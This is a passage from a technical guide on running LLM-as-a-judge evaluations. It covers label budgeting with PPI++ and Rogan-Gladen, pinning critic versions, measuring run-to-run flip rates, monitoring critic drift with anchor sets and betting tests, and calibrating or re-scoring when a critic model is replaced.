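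PPI++ is usually the better choice when people can label a fresh random sample of each system's answers. It also suits graded scores, because extending Rogan-Gladen to a six-level scale requires estimating 30 error rates. Rogan-Gladen is more useful when the gold set has a different share of good answers than the system's output, perhaps because the evaluator deliberately added bad answers. Those bad answers must still be typical of the ones the critic will see, or the measured specificity will be wrong.

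*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a related method that converts a critic's continuous scores into estimates of human scores. That method needed fewer labels than Rogan-Gladen, but Rogan-Gladen was more robust when the evaluator could not control which items had labels.

### How many labels to buy

The evaluator should first decide how small a difference the test needs to detect. Suppose the goal is a margin of 5 points on the difference between systems A and B, and the critic's verdicts cost almost nothing. If people label separate random samples from the two systems, each system needs about this many labels:

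| Method | Labels per system |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 740 |
| Rogan-Gladen, each system's own error rates | 960 |
| PPI++ | 410 |

Halving the margin would take four times as many labels. PPI++ saves labels according to the correlation ρ between the critic's verdicts and the human labels. With unlimited test items, it multiplies the value of each label by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

The correlation is 0.71 for system A and 0.62 for system B, so each label combined with the critic's scores is as informative as 2.0 labels alone for A and 1.6 for B. At a correlation of 0.3, it would be as informative as only 1.1 labels.

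The Rogan-Gladen correction needs a much better critic before it reduces the need for human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* calculates that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to beat human labels alone at even one true pass rate. When both are 90%, the correction is better for true pass rates between 17% and 83%. In a test on Chatbot Arena, none of seven critics met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval.

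*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison for eight models that judged one another's answers. The correction needed fewer labels than direct human checking in only 6 of 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts would take four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. In the six favourable pairings, the critic saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. These figures apply to Rogan-Gladen, so PPI++ might save labels in more pairings.

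The mix of good and bad gold items also affects the Rogan-Gladen margin. Choi and colleagues give the best ratio of good to bad items as

θ × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)) : (1 − θ) × √(specificity × (1 − specificity))

For the critic in the 80% example, the best split of 200 gold items is about 132 good and 68 bad, instead of 160 and 40. With unlimited test items, this would narrow the margin from 9.9 to 9.3 points. But people would have to label about 340 random answers to find 68 bad ones, which would take more work than the improvement is worth. Calculating the best split is more useful when the evaluator already has a supply of known bad answers. Since the error rates aren't known in advance, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests estimating them from a pilot of about ten good and ten bad items.

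Labelling both systems' answers to the same questions can save more human labels. If the correlation between their successes is 0.5, comparing them question by question halves the number needed, from 740 to 370 per system. The critic may then add little, because two versions of an agent tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which leaves few differences for the critic to predict. In Li's study, adding the critic's verdicts to 80 tasks with known outcomes narrowed the interval by only 5%.

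Researchers can also use a system's stated confidence to choose which answers people check. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by stated confidence, then sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 human labels, the typical error in the estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. This method works even if the system is overconfident, because the confidence scores only determine the groups, and the accuracy estimate comes from the human labels. Taking equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.6 points, because too many of the labels went to small groups.

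## Fixing the critic's version and watching for silent changes

A correction for a critic's errors holds only while the critic stays the same, because its sensitivity and specificity were measured on one version. An evaluator can prevent some changes by pinning the version and detect others by periodically having the critic re-score the same human-labelled answers.

### What to fix and log

A critic is more than a model. A change to any of the parts below can move its scores.

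| Part | What to record | A change that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The dated snapshot and the version that the server reports, or a hash of the weights | A model name starts to point to a newer model |
| Prompt, rubric and examples | The full text, with a hash | A colleague rewords one criterion |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, output limit and reasoning budget | The provider changes a default |
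| Parser and fallback rule | The code, and what it records when it finds no verdict | Unreadable replies start to count as ties |
| Every call | The final prompt, raw reply, date and platform | Replies get longer and lose their endings |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file does. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely word.

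A log of only the model, prompt and scores leaves out the raw replies and settings that can explain a failure. Ayyagari traced his parser failures with Gemini 2.5 Pro to replies that hit the output limit of 4,096 tokens before reaching the verdict. He thinks the model was repeating itself, probably because he had set its reasoning budget to the minimum, 128 tokens.

These records are safer outside the provider's own tools. OpenAI, for example, plans to shut down its stored-prompt service and evaluation platform on 30 November 2026. Providers can also remove settings. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude 4.7 and later models return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but the default, so nobody can run them as critics at temperature zero.

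### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is one fixed release of a model, while an alias is a name that the provider can reassign to a different snapshot. Google moves its "latest" aliases to each new release and gives two weeks' notice by email. According to a copy of Google's changelog on Tech Dev Notes (2026), `gemini-flash-latest` began to point to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026. Any evaluation that used this alias changed critics that day, even if its code stayed the same. Google Cloud's *model versions* also describes aliases that move to the newest stable model.

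A model name without a date can be either an alias or a fixed snapshot. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation.

Providers also make different promises about whether the model behind a fixed name can change. According to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, models with the same snapshot date are identical on all platforms and do not change. Google promises only that its stable models "usually don't change". The evaluator should look up what a name refers to before using it, then log the version returned with each reply.

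### How long a snapshot lasts

Pinning a snapshot doesn't keep it available. The main providers had these terms in autumn 2026:

| Provider | Minimum notice before retirement | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: notice on 14 October 2026, shutdown on 14 January 2027 |
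| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on 30 September 2026, retirement on 30 November 2026 |
| Google | 2 weeks for previews | No retirement date for Gemini 2.5, but new users lost access on 18 September 2026 |

The three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 seem to fall short of OpenAI's own six-month minimum for generally available models, so a long project shouldn't rely on that minimum. Anthropic's dates apply only to platforms it operates, and Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own.

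These schedules are short compared with the life of a published result. Ayyagari's study appeared in September 2026, two months before the retirement date of one of his four critics, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google now offers the Gemini 2.5 models, including his main critic, Gemini 2.5 Pro, through its own interface only to people who have used them before. He also planned to compare two snapshots of Gemini Pro, but the platform withdrew the older one during the study.

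Arena-Hard's fixed opponent, the GPT-4 snapshot `gpt-4-0314`, shut down on 26 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Its saved answers still work as a baseline, but it can't answer new prompts. A retired critic is a bigger problem, because its old verdicts don't apply to new answers. OpenAI's list of models includes a `shutdown_date` field, so a program can check for approaching dates.

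### Hosted critics and open weights

An evaluator who downloads a model's weights can keep using them indefinitely and can confirm with a hash that the file has not changed. But the same weights can give different replies under different serving software, numerical precision or hardware, so those belong in the log too. Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company gives up much of the advantage, because the company controls the weights, software, precision and hardware.

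The main drawback of downloadable critics is lower accuracy. In Pombal and colleagues' programming test, even the best one made more mistakes than GPT-5. An evaluator who prefers a hosted critic can also score the same items with a downloaded one, which stays fixed, and compare the results. If only the hosted critic's scores fall, it may have changed, or the weaker downloaded critic may have missed a real decline.

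### What pinning leaves

Even a pinned critic at temperature zero can give different verdicts on the same request. Ayyagari ran each of his four critics ten times on stored answers from ten models. He calculated each item's flip rate as the share of the 45 pairs of runs whose verdicts differed. If a critic chose answer A seven times and answer B three times, 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 pairs differ, so the flip rate is 47%. The table gives the averages over all items.

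| Critic | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed | 14.71% |

Between 0.13% and 9.7% of the pairwise verdicts on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 flipped. MT-Bench scores each answer separately, so its column shows how often there was a change in which of two models scored higher.

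Verdicts on most items were the same in every run. Gemini's verdict varied on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those its runs disagreed 39.6% of the time, which gives the overall average of 4.94%. All four critics had similar disagreement rates on the items where their verdicts varied, between 34% and 40%, but the number of such items differed between critics.

When Gemini was the critic, the top places stayed the same in every run, but Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked lower, had almost equal win rates on AlpacaEval and swapped places in four of the ten runs. Haiku had the lowest flip rate, yet its top five on Arena-Hard changed in at least 36% of the pairs of runs because two models were nearly tied for fifth place. Even a very consistent critic can produce a list that changes between runs if the cut-off falls between two nearly tied systems.

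Ayyagari did not establish why the verdicts changed, but lists three likely causes. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. That order can depend on how many requests the server handles together. Some models send each token through only a few of their internal subnetworks, and which ones they use can depend on other customers' requests. Finally, the provider may spread requests over different kinds of hardware. When two options are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change a word, and eventually a verdict.

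He only partly fixed his critics' versions. He called the critics through aliases and checked that the server reported the same version throughout, but a provider can alter its serving software without changing that version. All four critics also ran on one cloud platform, and he did not turn off caching, which lets a provider answer a repeated request with a stored reply. Caching would make a critic look steadier than it is, so the true flip rates may be higher, and caching may explain some of Haiku's apparent steadiness. The study doesn't show how steady an open-weight critic would be on a machine that the evaluator controls.

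Pinning the critic's version still removes a larger source of change than the variation between runs. Ayyagari found that the overall Arena-Hard rankings from Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 ordered roughly five of the 45 pairs of models differently. Rankings from two runs of the same Sonnet critic differed on two pairs on average.

### Critic noise and the choice of prompts

A leaderboard would also change if its developers had picked different prompts. Ayyagari separated this uncertainty from the critic's noise by resampling the prompts, the runs, or both. Each ten-model leaderboard has nine pairs of neighbouring models. The table shows how many of those pairs he could not reliably rank on Arena-Hard.

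| Critic | Prompts vary | Runs vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

The critic's noise alone was enough to make three or four neighbouring pairs impossible to tell apart, but the choice of prompts had already done this to most of them. So a perfectly repeatable critic would have left nearly as many pairs unresolved.

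A rough calculation shows that adding prompts reduces the standard error more than re-running the critic does. With only two possible verdicts, variation between runs contributes half the flip rate to the variance of each verdict, or about 0.025 for Gemini on Arena-Hard, out of a total of 0.25 when the win rate is near 50%. The standard error on 500 prompts is then 2.2 points. Averaging over unlimited re-runs would reduce it to 2.1 points, while doubling the number of prompts would reduce it to 1.6.

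Re-runs matter more when someone acts on individual verdicts, for example to pick training examples. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, with caching turned off, for any published leaderboard entry. Five runs still give little information about a single item. If an answer loses all five, its chance of winning the next one could be as high as about 45%.

### Has the product or the critic changed?

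Suppose the support agent that answers refund questions has averaged 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and this month it averages 0.72. Its replies may have become worse, or the critic may have become harsher. To help find out which, the critic can re-score old replies that people have already labelled, because changes to the agent can't alter those replies. Scoring more of the new replies wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

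*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns this idea into a continuous monitor with two parts. The main part tracks the product. A cheap critic scores every reply, a strong critic scores a sample of them, and the monitor combines the two sets of scores much as prediction-powered inference does. It raises an alarm when the evidence shows that the average score for some topic and criterion has fallen more than 0.05 below its healthy level. Keeping the topics separate matters because a version that pooled them never detected a mild decline confined to one topic.

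The second part watches the strong critic through an anchor set. In Li's main set-up this contains 200 items with human labels, which play no part in setting up the main monitor. After every fifth product item, the strong critic re-scores one anchor chosen at random. The monitor then calculates

gap = (critic's score − human score + 1) / 2

which always lies between 0 and 1. The baseline is the average gap over the whole anchor set when monitoring begins. The critic doesn't have to agree with people for this to work, since a critic that has always scored 0.05 too high simply has a baseline of 0.525. Only a change in its disagreement with people counts as evidence.

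### Evidence that can be checked at any time

A team that tests for a change in the critic every week will eventually get a false alarm. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 weeks is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a measure of evidence that stays valid however often the team checks it.

Li uses a betting scheme. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the critic has become harsher. Each re-scored anchor multiplies the gambler's wealth by

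1 + λ × (baseline − gap)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen using earlier anchors only. A second gambler bets that the critic has become more lenient, with the sign of the difference reversed. If the critic has not changed, the gap equals the baseline on average, so neither gambler can expect to gain. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that a gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α to at most α.

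Five scoring criteria and two directions make ten gamblers. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 10%, each gambler raises the alarm only when its wealth reaches 10/0.1, or 100. Suppose the critic's scores drop by 0.12, which lowers the gap from 0.525 to 0.465. If every anchor has exactly that gap and λ = 2, each one multiplies the wealth by 1.12, and 41 anchors bring it past 100. With one anchor for every five product items, the alarm comes after about 205 items. Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, so the bets must be smaller and the alarm takes longer.

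### The guard window and the race between alarms

A harsher critic also lowers the product's scores, so both alarms may go off. Under Li's rule, the team attributes the change to the critic if the anchor alarm comes before the main alarm, or within a set number of items after it, called the guard window. If the main alarm comes at item 900 and the window is 300 items, the team waits until item 1,200 before concluding that the product has changed.

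The rule works only if re-scoring the anchors reveals a change in the critic quickly enough. Li tested it on simulated streams of 1,200 items with a change at item 300, using human-rated assistant answers from HelpSteer2 and human-rated summaries from the TL;DR dataset. In one test, the critic's scores dropped by 0.25 while the product stayed the same. With 200 anchors and one re-scored after every fifth item, the monitor correctly attributed the drop to the critic in all 60 HelpSteer2 streams. With 50 anchors and one re-scored after every 20th item, it wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of the 60.

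A more sensitive main monitor can therefore make attribution worse. If the strong critic scores a larger sample of the product's replies, a change in its harshness sets off the main alarm sooner. In one comparison on HelpSteer2, with the anchors and a window of 50 items held fixed, Li's monitor attributed 3% of critic changes to the product with the cheapest main monitor and 33% with the most sensitive one. A team that increases its sample needs to re-score anchors more often or widen the window.

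The only drawback of a wider window is that it takes more time. Li gave the same critic a stricter prompt, which lowered most of its HelpSteer2 scores by 0.04 to 0.15. In half of the 120 streams, the product declined as well. The monitor wrongly attributed 29 of the changes to the product with a window of 50 items, 18 with 150 items, and 10 with 300 items. When the critic stayed the same, the wider windows didn't reduce the number of real product declines the monitor detected.

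### How well the monitor worked

Li also replaced the strong critic, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored most criteria slightly higher, by up to 0.07. Li calls this a silent version change, although a provider would be unlikely to replace a Pro model with a Flash model under the same name. Whether the change was detected depended heavily on the number of anchors and how often the critic re-scored each one.

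| Anchors | One re-scored after every | Changes caught on HelpSteer2 | Changes caught on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | 8 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

The 60 out of 60 result seems to include two early false alarms, because another comparison in the paper gives a 97% detection rate for the same test and appears to leave out alarms that came before the change. The typical alarm also came about 500 items after the change, so a product with little traffic could run for weeks on a changed critic.

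The monitor never attributed this change to the product, but this was a weak test because the new critic was more lenient and the main monitor detects only falling scores. The stricter prompt tested attribution properly. The risk with a lenient critic is instead that it can hide a real decline in the product.

Li compared the betting scheme with a z-test on the most recent anchors, run at the 5% level after every new anchor. When nothing had changed, the repeated z-test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams on HelpSteer2 and 67% on TL;DR, compared with 3% for the betting scheme on both. Page-Hinkley, an older method for detecting changes, had false-alarm rates of 8% and 3% after calibration on separate streams, but it detected the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of streams on HelpSteer2 and 40% on TL;DR.

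### What the monitor costs

Li expresses the cost as a share of the cost of having the strong critic score everything. The cheap critic accounts for 0.125, a 30% sample by the strong critic for 0.30, and the anchors for 0.20. The measured total was about 0.64. At Li's prices, 100,000 items would cost about $100 instead of $156. A wider guard window raises the share slightly, to about 0.7 on HelpSteer2. None of these figures includes the human labels, which could easily cost more than the critic.

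A cheaper configuration, with fewer strong scores and sparse anchors, lowers the share to 0.21 but misses most product declines. Even the more expensive configuration detected only 41 of 60 declines on HelpSteer2, though it detected 56 of 60 on TL;DR. At a few thousand items a month, the saving is a few dollars at most, so the team may do better to have the strong critic score everything. The main alarm would then react faster, so the anchors would have to react faster too.

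### Using anchors with a live critic

Li's experiments replayed stored scores, so an anchor received the same score every time until the simulated change. A live critic also has the run-to-run noise that Ayyagari measured. If the critic scores each anchor only once at the start, this noise makes the baseline slightly wrong, and a monitor that runs long enough will eventually flag the error as a change. Suppose repeated scores for the same anchor vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. One pass over 200 anchors gives a baseline with a standard error of 0.007, and averaging five passes reduces it to 0.003. Even the one-pass error is small compared with the shifts in Li's tests, but the extra passes take little compute.

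The anchors should also resemble the product's current work. Li's scheme pools all topics, so it would be slow to detect a critic that had changed only on questions about code. People's standards can change as well. If the company shortens its refund deadline, a reply labeled acceptable earlier may now be wrong, and a critic with an updated rubric will appear to have drifted. The team then needs new labels and a new baseline.

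An alarm attributed to the product may instead be caused by customers asking harder questions. The team can check by running the previous version of the agent on the new questions. If that version also scores lower than it used to, the questions are probably the cause.

When the anchors suggest that the critic has changed, the team can look for the cause in the log. A changed hash means that someone edited the prompt or parser, and a changed version string means that the model is new. If everything in the log matches, the provider may have altered something that it doesn't report. Li's rule reports only the critic when both alarms go off close together, so the product may have declined too. Until the team has a critic it trusts again, people need to label a sample of recent replies to check whether it did.

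## Replacing a critic and re-scoring old results

Every long-running evaluation eventually needs a new critic, because the provider retires the old one or a better model appears. The new critic may score the same answers differently. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for a Brazilian national exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 between terms would have recorded a steep drop in scores even if its pupils wrote just as well as before. Checking each version's correlation with human scores would not have revealed the problem, because the correlations were nearly the same (0.51 and 0.53).

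### Why old answers have to be stored

Scores from two critics should not appear on one chart unless the new critic has also scored the old answers. Suppose the old critic gave version 1 of the refund agent 0.80, and the new critic gives version 1's stored answers 0.70 and version 2's answers 0.74. Version 2 scores 0.04 higher than version 1 with the same critic, but a chart mixing the two critics' scores would show a drop of 0.06.

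This comparison is possible only if someone kept version 1's answers. Generating them again may not work, because version 1 may no longer run, and if it did, its answers would be somewhat different. A log of every critic call contains most of what the evaluator needs, since the final prompt includes the question, the answer and the rubric. Files and images may need separate storage. Re-scoring is cheap when the critic's replies are short. Sunkavalli made 110,571 calls for about $460, so re-scoring 10,000 stored answers at that price would cost about $42.

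According to *JudgeArena* (2026), the first version of the Arena-Hard benchmark used a GPT-4 Turbo snapshot as its critic, while version 2.0 uses GPT-4.1 by default and Gemini 2.5 on its official leaderboard. The prompts and the fixed opponents changed as well, so a model's scores on the two versions can't be compared.

Replacing a critic sometimes makes almost no difference to scores. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-grade stored answers to 22 cybersecurity tasks that GPT-5.4 had already graded. The two critics agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and no model's score moved by more than 0.22 points. Evaluators can't assume this will happen, but they can run a small test to see what kind of change to expect.

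### Three kinds of change

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a critic's score as the result of three steps. The critic assesses an item on several criteria, combines those assessments using weights, and converts the total into a number on the scale. With two criteria,

score = g(w₁ × soundness + w₂ × novelty + b)

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights, b is a constant, and g converts the total into the reported score. A new version can change any of these. In the invented example below, the old critic weights soundness and novelty equally.

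| Proposal | Soundness, novelty | Old score | Origin moves | Order changes | Resolution is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 4 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 7 |
| B | 6, 6 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7 |
| C | 3, 8 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.75 | 7 |

- Origin: b changes, so every score rises or falls together and the ranking stays the same. The evaluator can calibrate, which means converting old scores to the new scale.
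- Order: the weights change, so some pairs of items swap places. In the table, novelty now counts three times as much as soundness, and C goes from last to first. The evaluator has to re-score the old items or keep the old critic.
- Resolution: g becomes almost flat, so nearly every item gets the same score. The evaluator should not deploy the critic with that prompt.

The example also shows the limits of calibration. Adding 0.08 to every old score would make the old average match the average in the "order changes" column, but C would still be last because this conversion is a monotone map, meaning it never reverses the order of two scores. A and B both had an old score of 6.0 and would need to become 5.0 and 6.0, but no formula that uses only the old score can give them different values.

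### What three version changes did

Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of open-weight critics: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. Each critic scored research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, for which human reviewers' soundness scores and verified flaws were available. The 348 proposals included 48 anchors, of which 12 were sound, 12 had known flaws and 24 were ordinary. Zhang and Yang used a separate pool of 220 proposals to check whether results from the anchors carried over.

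Hashes identified the exact model weights, and the proposals stayed the same, so a change in scores could only come from the critic. The researchers preregistered the study, fixing the prompts, measures and analysis code for each of six stages before collecting that stage's scores. They added some checks later.

The table gives shifts in standard deviations of the scores. "Separation" is the difference between the average scores that one critic, old or new, gives to sound and flawed anchors, also in standard deviations.

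| Pair | Shift on anchors | Shift on the pool | Separation, old to new | Top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% |

The pool results for Mistral cover 300 proposals. Gemma's shift on the pool is compatible with zero, and its shift on the anchors was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

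Some of the turnover in the top 30% would have happened without changing the critic's version, because a critic's scores vary between runs. Zhang and Yang therefore had each critic score the pool a second time. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Pair | τ between versions | Lowest τ between repeat runs of one version | Extra turnover in the top 30% |
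|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.61 | 0.68 | 12 points |
| Gemma | 0.51 | 0.70 | 35 points |
| Mistral | 0.19 | 0.34 | 14 points |

The last column is the turnover between versions minus the average turnover between repeat runs. It implies that about 38%, 52% and 34% of the top 30% changed, which doesn't match the earlier figures for Gemma and Mistral. Tie-breaking may explain part of the mismatch, since it largely determines Mistral's top 30%. Gemma's order changed far more than repeat noise can explain, but the evidence for Qwen is weaker.

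Mistral Small 3.2's scores no longer separated most proposals. It gave 93% of them the same score, which left 86% of pairs tied. The fault was in the final score, not in the software or the model's reading of the proposals. Every reply was readable and discussed the particular proposal, and when the prompt asked only for a list of defects, the model listed more for flawed anchors than for sound ones.

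Changing the temperature didn't help, but rewording the prompt raised the spread of scores from 0.31 points to 0.53, still below the 0.94 for version 3.1. On 48 pieces of code, the same model used a normal range of scores. The evaluator therefore has to test a new critic on the task and prompt it will use.

### Newer critics are not always stricter

People often expect a newer critic to be harsher. Zhang and Yang's results contradict that as a general rule, since Qwen became more lenient. Sunkavalli's essay scores also moved in both directions:

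| Old and new critic | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A better critic can be more lenient or stricter, depending on the mistakes the old one made. Qwen 3.5 had scored sound proposals too low, so correcting this raised the average, whereas Gemma 3 had scored flawed ones too high. The direction can also depend on the task. Qwen's clear shift on proposals shrank to 0.08 standard deviations on code, which is compatible with zero. Yang and colleagues compared upgrades and found that a newer version does not guarantee better judgments.

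New versions might also score differently because they know more about the subject. Zhang and Yang tested this by giving Qwen and Gemma critics the same facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap between versions by 0.06 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.04 to +0.16. However, another model had extracted those facts, and they touched on only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had verified. Expert notes on the flaws might still bring the versions' scores closer together.

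### What calibration can repair

Calibration corrects the average gap between old and new scores better than it corrects the gaps on individual proposals. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line to 80 random proposals from the pool to convert old Qwen scores to the new scale. It typically removed about 81% of the average gap on the other proposals. But even a line fitted to the whole pool reduced the spread of the gaps on individual proposals by less than 8%, for both Qwen and Gemma.

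For Qwen, much of that remaining spread was noise, because the gap on a given proposal was barely repeatable (reliability 0.25 out of 1). For Gemma, it was mostly real (0.81). Compared with Gemma 3, Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. The low τ and the failure of the straight line are better evidence that the order changed than this reversal, which could also come from stretching the same ranking over a wider range.

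The new ranking may be better. Gemma 4's scores correlated at 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five critics. If the new ranking is better, the evaluator has more reason to re-score the old items than to preserve their old ranking.

Calibration can do harm if the anchors are poorly chosen. Gemma 3 scored every anchor between 6 and 8, a range too narrow for fitting a line. The fitted line was far too steep and increased the average gap from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations.

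A calibrated average can also hide many wrong verdicts. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to calibrate each Sonnet version, which on average removed the false 133-point decline. A single calibration would usually be accurate to within 13 points. But with Nova Lite, calibration still left 26% of essays on the wrong side of a 600-point pass mark, down from 57%. These percentages are approximate because the human scores also contain errors.

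### Testing a replacement

Zhang and Yang propose a compatibility test of about 200 calls. The test runs its checks in a fixed order because calibrating a critic that gives everything the same score would be pointless.

1. Choose about 48 stored items from the task the critic will judge. Stratify them, which means deliberately including known good items, items with known flaws and ordinary ones, and make sure they cover the whole range of scores.
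2. Have the old and new critics score every item at least twice, with the same prompt and settings. Two runs of each critic on 48 items take 192 calls.
3. Check resolution. If the new critic gives more than half the items the same score, or separates good from flawed items by less than 0.30 standard deviations, do not deploy it. A different prompt may help, but it needs its own test.
4. Check order. If the two critics' rankings agree less than repeat runs of either critic do, re-score the old outputs or keep the old critic.
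5. Check origin. If more than 10% of items end up on the other side of the pass mark, calibrate using the anchors.
6. Repeat the comparison on a random sample of real outputs before acting on the result.

Step 3 needs more than one measure. When Zhang and Yang resampled the anchors, Mistral's separation fell below the 0.30 threshold only 51% of the time, even though its scores were clearly bunched. About 24 stratified anchors were enough to diagnose healthy critics. Random selection often left small sets without any good or flawed items to compare.

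Step 6 matters because anchors are deliberately unusual. They overstated Gemma's shift and understated the shift between two versions of GPT.

### Two later tests and the limits of the thresholds

After fixing the thresholds, Zhang and Yang tried the method on two pairs of hosted critics. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors. It still separated good from flawed items well, but 12.5% of verdicts changed at a pass mark of 6, so their rule required calibration.

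On the 220 pool proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and 33% of the verdicts changed. Calibration reduced that to 19%. Calibration could not change which proposals were in the top 30%, because a monotone map preserves the ranking. The two versions' selections differed by 27%, compared with 18% between two runs of GPT-5.5.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its cheaper V4 Flash. The rule again required calibration, but the researchers didn't repeat the comparison on the pool, so they didn't test whether calibration would have helped.

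These results only partly support the thresholds. The rule used for the hosted critics checked resolution and the pass mark but not order. On the anchors, τ between the two GPT versions was 0.85, slightly below the 0.89 and 0.92 between repeat runs, so the change of version would have failed the published order check and required re-scoring instead of calibration. Qwen, which the researchers describe as mainly an origin change, would also have failed. The check has no margin for small differences, so many upgrades may fail it.

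The researchers say that they set the thresholds by convention and formalised them after seeing much of the data. Three pairs of open-weight critics and two hosted pairs are too few to establish how often the rule is right. Results close to a threshold are especially uncertain. When the researchers drew smaller sets of anchors for the GPT pair, whose 12.5% was near the 10% limit, only about 70% of the sets gave the same diagnosis. They also haven't tested the rule in practice on a switch to another developer's model, although such a switch usually reordered the proposals more than an upgrade did.

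Re-scoring the old outputs is therefore the safer default when they are available and the new critic passes the resolution check. Calibration is still useful for adjusting a pass mark that people chose for the old critic, and for converting old scores whose outputs are lost.

### Critics trained for judging

Some evaluators fine-tune a small model to act as a critic. Such a critic can become outdated even if nobody changes it, because the systems it judges improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three models to choose the correct answer from a pair. One set of training answers came from older, weaker models such as Gemma 2 9B, and another from newer, stronger ones such as Gemma 3 12B.

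On mathematics problems, every critic trained on older models' answers was less accurate on newer models' answers. Retraining on newer answers improved accuracy on the same newer test items in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points, which suggests that the drop did not occur only because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot.

The retrained critics judged old answers about as well as the original critics did, and sometimes better, so an evaluator can use the retrained critic to re-score the whole archive. The evidence covers only questions with checkable answers, so it may not apply to matters of taste. The critics were also usually less accurate on questions absent from their training, which is another reason to check them on new material.

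### Publishing the overlap

During an overlap period, the old and new critics score the same outputs. The evaluator can plot each critic's scores as a separate line on a published chart, with the overlap visible and the re-scored old results on the new critic's line. Readers also need the critics' exact versions, the number of items both scored, the average shift in scores, how closely the two rankings agree, and how much each critic's scores vary when it scores the same output again. For a leaderboard, it helps to show the ranking from each critic. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a test of workplace agents, found that capable critics broadly agreed on the strongest and weakest systems but ranked those in the middle differently.

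Both versions of the critic have to score enough of the same items to detect the smallest shift that matters. In Sunkavalli's simulations, scoring 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions took about 100 essays.

If a leaderboard's maintainers can't re-score everything, they should publish a separate edition for each critic and label the old scores with the critic that produced them. *EnterpriseClawBench* also advises against mixing scores from different critics in one leaderboard, because some critics give higher scores to the same work than others do.

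### When the old critic has been retired
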